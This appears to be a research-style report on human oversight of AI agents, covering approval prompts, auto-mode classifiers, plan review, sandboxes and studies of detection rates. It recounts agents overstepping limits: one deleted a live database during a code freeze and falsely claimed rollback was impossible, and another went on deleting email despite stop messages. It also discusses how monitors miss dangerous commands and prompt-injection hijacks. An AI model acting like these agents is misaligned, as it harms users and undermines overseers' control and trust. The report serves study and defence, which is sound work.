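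Much of the disagreement depends on why supervisors fail. Stronger rules could have helped the Polish advisers, who might have done better with smaller caseloads and managers who accepted overrides. Rules can help much less when the task is beyond a person. The EDPS quotes Bainbridge's argument that a person has "an impossible task" if they must check a machine in real time when it does the job better than they do.

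Laux accepts much of Green's case for evidence but sees a limit to it. Deaths and injuries are fairly clear measures of safety, whereas people disagree about what a fair decision is. A written justification could therefore create a false sense of certainty. Laux's answer is to "institutionalise distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that supervisors will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated. He proposes six principles:

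- **Justification:** institutions justify their use of AI and the competence of its overseers.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so they depend less on pleasing a client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide, so one person's bias or bad motives matter less.
- **Limited competence:** each oversight body has a narrow remit.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can challenge decisions in court.
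- **Transparency:** institutions disclose how the oversight works and whether it is more than symbolic.

These principles address incentives, which the AI Act largely neglects, but they can conflict. Laux acknowledges that rotating auditors may deprive them of the experience they need. He designed the principles mainly for public institutions and did not test them, so they are more a starting point for design than a proven remedy.

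The EDPS shares Green's worry that a human presence can excuse a defective system, but it would strengthen oversight as one safeguard among several. In a paper that offers no legal interpretation, it recommends that supervisors practise on examples of system failure and, when there is time, record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. It also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions and regular external audits. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. Organisations would then no longer benefit from adding a nominal reviewer. This approach resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA.

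The EDPS cites an experiment that shows the obstacles to such measures. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions, some advised by an AI designed to reduce bias and others by one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS concludes that organisations have to change their culture, though Green could cite the same result as a reason not to rely on the professionals at all.

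Testing would help settle which of them is right about a given system. Laux thought that reading a duty to test human oversight into the draft AI Act would go too far. Articles 14 and 26 of the adopted Act do not expressly require deployers to test whether their supervisors catch errors.

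## What a person approving an AI agent's actions can see and stop

Users of most coding agents can already refuse an action and press a key to stop the work, which are two of the powers listed in Article 14. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as running commands or sending messages. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run software, often on the user's computer. Their users can approve single actions, approve a plan, or let the agent work and interrupt it.

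### How people approve an agent's work

A *permission prompt* lets a person approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a prompt appears before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval only for actions that reach outside it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Session-wide approval saves time, but it covers later commands that the user has not seen.

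Refusing an action does not necessarily end the task. For example, when Claude Code first asks to read a file outside the project, it keeps working whether the user approves or refuses.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. It normally cannot edit the source files until the user approves the plan. The user can edit the plan directly, or refuse it and say what to change, and the agent then continues planning. A user who approves also chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent proceed without routine prompts, so one approval can cover many commands that the agent has not yet written. Shift+Tab normally takes the user out of plan mode, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan, so a user could approve it by accident. Similar designs caused mode confusion among pilots.

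A user who only watches sees a running record of the work. According to Anthropic's list of shortcuts, pressing Escape interrupts Claude Code, and pressing it twice opens a menu for returning to an earlier point. Returning restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but it does not undo changes made by shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or most edits by *subagents*, the helper agents that the main agent starts.

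| | Approving one action | Approving a plan | Watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The proposed command or edit | A description of the intended work | A record of actions as they happen |
| What the agent does meanwhile | Waits | Waits, after exploring the project | Keeps working |
| What a refusal does | Blocks the action, though the task may continue | Returns the agent to planning | Interrupts the work but leaves finished actions in place |

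People approve fewer individual actions than they used to. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August, new sessions on several paid plans would start in *auto mode*, where a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews actions. In late October, Anthropic began extending this default to most of its Claude apps. Users still approve plans and any action that their own rules require a prompt for. Prompts also return if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

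Codex has a similar option, in which a second agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. However, OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewing agent checks the retry too and can refuse it again. The user would then have to change the settings or run the command by hand.

### Time at the prompt and time while watching

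A permission prompt halts the agent until the user answers, so the user can spend an hour examining one command. But unfinished work puts pressure on them to answer quickly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 720 would have stopped to wait for a person. At 30 seconds each, those decisions would take six hours. The agent would also sit idle whenever it needed approval while the user was in a meeting or asleep.

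Some users respond by approving commands in advance. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run without a prompt. Since a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, this rule removes much of the protection that prompts provide.

A person who only watches has the opposite problem, because the agent keeps working while they read. The median turn in Claude Code, the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop, lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. If the agent produces 900 words of commands and output in that time, someone who reads 240 words a minute can read 180 of them, without stopping to think. Falling behind matters more on long turns, and the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three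 months.

Many users do not watch their agents continuously. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes running three or four sessions at once and checking on them when he needs to. He goes back to reviewing actions himself when the work affects other teams.

This division makes sense because watching works for mistakes that develop slowly. If an agent spends ten minutes building the wrong feature, a user who looks after five can stop it and prevent half the wasted work. But a command that deletes a folder may finish before the user has read it, so only a check beforehand can stop it.

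### One command with several possible effects

A prompt gives the user time to check a command, but its text may not contain what they need to know. Suppose a developer asks an agent to rebuild a website, and the agent requests permission to run:

`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"`

The first part deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. `$BUILD_DIR` is a variable, a name that stands for a folder chosen earlier. Programmers often use commands like this to clear out old generated files. What this one deletes depends on the variable's current value:

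- If it points to the folder of generated files, the agent can recreate everything it deletes.
- If an earlier script pointed it to the whole project, the command also deletes the source code, including any work the developer has not saved elsewhere.
- If it is empty, the command deletes nothing. But with `/*` added at the end, an empty variable would make the command try to delete nearly everything on the computer that the user has permission to delete.

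The prompt could look the same in the first two cases. To tell them apart, the developer has to look up the variable's value and perhaps check for unsaved work. An experienced developer may know to do this, but the command's text doesn't show that this time is different.

Anthropic's reviewing model also may not see where the variable in such a command got its value, and by default it blocks the command when it can't. The block clears if the user names the exact folder or the agent writes out the full path. Before a command that could discard work, Claude Code also checks whether the project contains uncommitted changes, which are changes not yet recorded in its version history. Anthropic describes this check as information for the reviewing model, not as part of the prompt that people see. If the prompt showed the full path and a warning about uncommitted changes, the developer could judge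 the command in seconds.

Sometimes the missing fact is what the user meant or who owns something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. An approval prompt showing only a job number would not have shown who owned it.

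The displayed text can also be incomplete. In February 2026, the developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email and other accounts, fixed a flaw in its approval prompts. OpenClaw (2026) describes the fix as preventing hidden commands from running under misleading approval text.

### Following plans, logs and reasoning traces

Besides the prompt, users can read the agent's plan, its log of actions and its *reasoning trace*, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this material is often too long, too fast and too scattered for a person to follow. In practice, users may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan. The paper also cites research in which the trace did not reflect what had led to the action, so a user could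 read such a trace carefully and still misunderstand why the agent acted.

A study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Relying on the plan is risky if approving it also turns off later approval prompts. A plan to "remove outdated files" may be sensible even if the command that carries it out points to the wrong folder.

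Mitchell and colleagues also cite work suggesting that watching an agent in real time can help people spot mistakes early. But the findings they report are mostly about people's habits and difficulties, and do not establish how many errors people miss when reading a log. By Fok and Weld's proposed standard for explanations, a list of the files an agent deleted should be more useful than its account of why it deleted them, because the user can check the list against the folder. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw record of its actions.

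### Reviewing code that someone else wrote

Many users let an agent edit files freely and review the result themselves afterwards. They don't have to read as fast as the agent works, because the finished code doesn't change while they review it. They can run it, ask a colleague about it or restore the previous version. But they have to understand code whose design choices they did not make.

Developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems. They tended to assume that code was correct if it passed its *unit tests*, small automatic checks on parts of a program. Passing tests is evidence only about the cases that somebody thought to test. If the agent misunderstood the task and also wrote the tests, the code and the tests may contain the same mistake.

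Experience in one area may not carry over to another. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts rely on AI too much when the work is slightly outside their expertise, such as when a skilled developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Shen and Tamkin's trial offers similar evidence, since the group with AI help fell furthest behind on finding errors. This is a problem for approval because people often use agents for work they do not know how to do themselves.

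The available studies do not show how much worse developers are at reviewing an agent's code than a colleague's. In both cases the reviewer has to reconstruct decisions they didn't make, but a colleague can usually explain them.

### A deleted database and an emptied inbox

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-company community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. Nine days and more than 100 hours into the work, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports the loss of 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin described the app as a demo, though the data was real.

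Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze and no mode in which users could discuss plans without the agent being able to change the app. Lemkin could be sure the agent would leave the database alone only if he stopped using it.

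He could reverse the deletion, but he did not know it because the agent had told him that rollback was impossible. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also covered database changes. The data was recovered, but the agent's false answer nearly prevented it. A supervisor who has to ask the agent what can be undone depends on the agent just when its actions need to be reversed.

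Lemkin's team also had not realised that the preview version and the live app shared one database, so they could not have judged the risk of a command that seemed to affect only the preview. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to a separate development database, so changes there do not directly alter live data, even if the agent disregards an instruction.

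The other incident involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who used OpenClaw to sort her email in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the program shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more text. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting her email, according to a post by Yue that Willison (2026) quotes.

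Her screenshot shows that she noticed within minutes and tried to intervene from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands to clear old messages. She wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini", the computer running the agent. She shut down its processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

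Yue noticed the problem, understood enough of it, decided to stop the agent and acted, but the override did not take effect. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told her OpenClaw already recognised the single word "stop" as a command. OpenClaw's 24 February release added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases. These match two of Yue's messages, though the release notes do not mention her. The phrase still has to be the whole message, and "Stop don't do anything" is not among the listed examples. A person in a hurry should not have to guess the right wording, and a stop button on the phone would have avoided the problem.

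Lemkin and Yue each set a limit by writing it into the conversation, where it worked only as long as the agent followed it. Limits that Claude Code users set this way can also fail. Auto mode's reviewing model blocks actions that conflict with an instruction such as "don't push", but Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message containing it. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a *deny rule*, a setting that blocks the action in every mode.

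These two cases are unusual and became public because their victims posted about them, so they cannot show how often attempts to stop an agent fail. They do illustrate why *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users also approved fewer actions individually. According to Resilient Cyber's summary of the data in *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

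Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they have less reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable reading, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers. Interruptions nearly doubled, but so did the use of automatic approval, and the agent still finished about ten of every eleven turns without interruption.

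The change in approval settings probably does not explain the whole increase. If it did, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when approving actions manually and 21% when approving automatically:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%, and 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%.

This calculation is rough because it treats all sessions as equally long and combines slightly different experience groups. But a 21-fold difference is large enough to suggest that something else changed too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, or recognise sooner when the agent is going wrong. People who found the agent frustrating may also have quit before their 750th session.

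Users can interrupt an agent to add a detail they forgot rather than to stop a mistake, and the interruption rate has the same limits as any other override rate.

These figures also predate the change of default. In the study, people tended to move towards automatic approval as they gained experience with the agent. Since August, many new users have started with automatic approval in their first session. The reviewing model may make that safer than it used to be, but how often experienced users interrupt the agent is poor evidence of how well beginners will supervise it.

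### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current designs make people worse at overseeing agents. A person approving an agent's actions has to judge each one as an expert would, remember the larger plan and foresee side effects, while trying to get their own work done. Since few prompts need careful thought, people fall back on quick, habitual judgements. Over time they also lose skill in the way Bainbridge described.

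Careless approvals could also lead to more careless approvals. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, agents could learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careful review even harder.

The claim about attention is well supported. It fits the vigilance research described earlier, and Anthropic found that paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. But a tired person can recover after a break, so these findings do not show a lasting loss of ability.

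The evidence for lasting harm is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of people who used AI to write essays or help with their work, and on developers' own reports. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, but this does not show that they would miss an agent's mistakes. The research on endoscopists was mixed, and the clearest experimental result, from Shen and Tamkin, concerned people learning something new. The slogan also does not distinguish between two causes. Someone who stops writing code may lose skill through lack of practice, but reading an agent's code closely is a kind of practice. A fair test would follow similar developers for months, vary how they supervise their agents, and regularly measure how well they find errors without help.

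In Anthropic's data, experienced users interrupt more often, and Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. Both findings suggest that users don't simply become passive. The gap between the rejection rates also suggests that the same people are more willing to exercise judgement when they have a meaningful choice. However, they may reject many plans over matters of taste, and neither rate measures how well they catch errors.

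Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives a person results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but the shift from approving actions to interrupting them shows that people do adapt their methods. It is still unclear whether interrupting catches more mistakes.

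Mitchell and colleagues accept part of the objection that better tools would solve the problem, but argue that explanations can be wrong and that no interface can fix a bad workload or bad incentives. Tools seem to deserve somewhat more credit. A developer who approves the `$BUILD_DIR` command without knowing which folder it will delete may be alert and skilled, and showing the full path would help immediately. Better tools would also have helped Yue, who was paying attention once the deletions began.

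Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both kinds of failure. Some would give people fewer and better decisions, for example by having an agent finish a unit of work before showing all its changes together. Others would have people record their own view before seeing the agent's, do some tasks without AI, or take enforced breaks. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, but warn that employers could use such data to judge staff performance. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. For example, a developer who has already allowed every "python" command to avoid prompts is unlikely to welcome being asked what assumption the next approval rests on.

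## How often people catch an agent's harmful actions, and what can replace the prompt

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how often people stop a harmful action when a permission prompt asks them to approve it. The testers did coding work in a prepared environment and answered prompts during it. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

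People refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which are the ones a second check needs to catch.

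It also matters whether the person or the classifier makes the final decision. If the testers could have released commands that the classifier blocked, and had answered as they did in the study, 800 dangerous blocked commands would have run. The testers saw no warnings, though, and people would probably take more care over a command that came with one.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the research on vigilance and rare targets. Some of it may instead reflect who reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly get through more of them.

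### How far the result applies

With 1,053 testers, chance alone is unlikely to have moved the 13.6% figure by more than about two percentage points. The set-up is a bigger source of doubt, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work, or less hard if they were in a hurry. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether a few people catch such commands reliably or everyone catches them occasionally by luck.

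Anthropic ran this comparison and also sells auto mode, the product that did better. It compared auto mode with typical users rather than careful ones. In an earlier post, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The largest gap is that Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for the testers. As a rough illustration, suppose they refused 3% of safe commands, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts in ordinary use. Their sensitivity (*d'*) would then be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, so they would be poor at recognising danger and very reluctant to refuse. Telling them to be stricter would not help much, because with the same *d'* they would have to refuse about two-thirds of safe commands to catch 89% of dangerous ones.

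The 3% refusal rate comes from different people doing different work, and some of those refusals were surely correct. If the testers' real false alarm rate was 0.5%, their *d'* was about 1.5.

### What users approve in ordinary work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier in the year. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were harmful, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The low refusal rate looks more worrying next to the 39% of plans that the same users reject and the 13.6% in the experiment.

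Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing, so the prompts often don't protect them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run unasked, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. In addition, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

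Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, and a model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

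The difference is hard to interpret because both percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 63 were seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including every harmful one, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Users also chose their own mode at the time. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Anthropic that he leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because they involve riskier work.

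### Results from other researchers

People did much better in an experiment where bad actions were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of those seven, while a model that reviewed the actions instead stopped about 54%.

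These participants made 18 decisions and saw a bad action every two or three prompts, whereas the 1,053 testers saw one in a whole session. The tasks also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that people can't judge an agent's actions.

Reviewing finished code seems to fall somewhere in between. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the checks provided. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they found the fault and 5.8 when they didn't, so time spent was a better sign of a good review than confidence.

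Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to take the same care with its approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%). They may have heard of more problems because they used agents more, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used them.

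*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among practitioners who answered questions about approval prompts, 48% said they read them carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such surveys, but approving a familiar, harmless command without reading it closely can be sensible.

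### The cost of refusing before a deadline

A developer who refuses a command loses time immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may fall on other people. Suppose refusing a safe command takes ten minutes of the developer's time, and approving a harmful one takes two hours of the developer's time in repairs. Refusing is then worthwhile for the developer only if the chance of harm exceeds about 8%. If the same mistake also takes 38 hours of colleagues' and customers' time, the employer would want a refusal whenever the chance exceeds 0.4%. If a deadline makes losing those ten minutes as bad for the developer as losing an hour would normally be, the developer's threshold rises to 33%, widening the gap.

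This can happen even when nobody forbids refusals. Half the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues admitted to sometimes approving code they didn't fully understand, to save the time of rewriting it, and 46% feared being blamed for such code. Those who approved it also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, though the correlation was weak (0.21). One developer who found that the agent made more work than it saved wrote, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."

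Supervision also takes effort that a manager may not see. In the same survey, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. An employer who counts only finished code will probably leave too little time for checking it.

Employers often seem to let individual developers set the limits on their agents. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. A team could agree on which actions need approval, so that a developer who refuses one is following a rule rather than holding everyone up. It could also give that developer another way to finish the job, such as a test copy of the database or a colleague who knows the production system. The water repair crews readily handed over jobs when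 another crew could do them.

### What each replacement leaves to the person

Developers and researchers have proposed several alternatives to a prompt for every action. Each leaves the user with authority over something different.

| Replacement | What the person decides | What can get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic review with escalation | The rules, and cases where the reviewer keeps blocking the agent | Harmful actions that the reviewer allows |
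| Fewer, weightier checkpoints | Every action of certain kinds | Harm from other kinds of action |
| Plan review | The goal and the method, before work starts | Commands that carry out the plan badly |
| Sandbox and undo | Whether to keep the results | Effects outside the sandbox, and damage nobody notices |
| Planted test prompts | Nothing new, since the tests only measure and exercise existing authority | Mistakes unlike the planted ones |

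**Automatic review** removes most of the interruptions. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

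Later versions of the classifier may be better. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made changes. In another outside evaluation, each of three Claude models faced 720 attempts to hijack it through instructions hidden in material it read. None succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection.

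Escalation gives the person less authority than it may appear to. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after the classifier has blocked several actions, so the person sees the cases the classifier flagged. Nobody reviews the actions it wrongly allowed, which are more dangerous.

An automatic reviewer can also be too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations, and 60% when the answer came with a detailed account of the work. The evidence of each error was always in view, so the high catch rate is weak evidence that the models would catch hidden errors. Anthropic's classifier does not see the agent's explanations, which should protect it from this influence.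 Anyone choosing an automatic reviewer should still ask for its false alarm rate as well as its catch rate.

**Fewer checkpoints** let people spend longer on each decision. A developer who spends five seconds on each of 200 prompts could instead spend more than three minutes on each of five decisions, but choosing those five is difficult. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. A program can recognise the first kind of case fairly easily, but an agent that has misunderstood an ambiguous instruction may not detect the ambiguity.

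Letting users write the rules does not solve this by itself. Another group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but they stopped only 40% of the bad actions, fewer than people who decided on each action separately. Of the 148 bad actions that went ahead, they had personally approved 133. A checkpoint also has to come before any irreversible action. Zhu and Cai point out that asking afterward only notifies the person and gives them no control.

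**Plan review** fits the way many developers already work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers did little real-time monitoring but set limits beforehand and planned the work with the agent. Plan review also suits the problems they most often correct. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Reviewing the plan can catch a misunderstanding early, but a risky command may not appear until later.

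### Trying an action before allowing it

A reviewer who reads only the command, whether human or AI, cannot judge an effect that the text does not reveal. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper to deal with this:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace and disconnects it from the network.
2. It runs the proposed command there and records what the command changes, which secrets it reads and where it tries to send data.
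3. An AI model compares these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 72% of the dangerous tasks without any approval, 63% with auto mode, and 8% with Caper. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of the safe twins, while the same model blocked 62% of them when it had to decide without seeing the effects.

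The researchers designed these tasks to defeat reviewers who read only text, and they ran auto mode with other companies' models, so the 63% doesn't estimate how the product performs. But the test does limit what we can conclude from Anthropic's 89%, which came from commands whose danger was clear to anyone who read them.

The ability to undo a change helps only if someone uses it. In another system the researchers tested, the agent saw a summary of its changes after each command and could reverse them. It reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs. Of the 36 runs in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. Undo also cannot recall a password that has left the computer, so Caper cuts the network connection. Commands that need the network then fail or have to work with simulated replies.

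A sandbox with undo probably preserves the most real authority, because a person can override the agent for as long as the old version is kept, rather than for only a few seconds. One developer in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues wanted it to be hard for an agent to cause a "large, silent failure". Undo lets a person reverse large failures, but they still need a list of the changes to discover silent ones.

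### Planted tests during ordinary work

An employer could occasionally plant a dangerous command that will not run, as Anthropic did. This would measure how many such commands developers catch, and seeing them more often could keep developers alert.

The alertness may not last. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. If the effect does fade that fast, occasional tests will be better for measuring vigilance than for maintaining it. Frequent tests bring back the interruptions that the other replacements remove, and developers will resent them if managers use the results for discipline.

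### Approval for high-stakes changes

Even Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Kunsman, who does this, said, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people caught only 5% of what the classifier missed, but they were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts. High-stakes changes are rarer, so a person can spend ten minutes on each, look up what the command will affect and ask whoever owns the system. If such a review caught 60% of the classifier's misses, the same share of bad actions that people caught in Yan's experiment, about 4% of dangerous commands would get through instead of 11%. Nobody has shown that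 it would catch that many, but even a modest improvement would be worth ten minutes when a change could destroy a company's data.

Willison, a software developer, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He wants more independent tests, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Limiting access is compatible with human approval. An agent without the password to the live database has to ask someone who has it, and can't get in if that person refuses.

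The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes a similar position in its companion report on agents. It accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task, and recommends that they decide at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. People should also be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent, or reverse its actions, at any time, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. Developers can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

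The last recommendation is the hardest to apply to high-stakes actions. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes a disaster less than once in 10,000 such actions, a developer would need to observe about 30,000 actions without a disaster. Few organisations make that many changes to their production systems under comparable conditions, and each new version of the agent would weaken the evidence from earlier versions.
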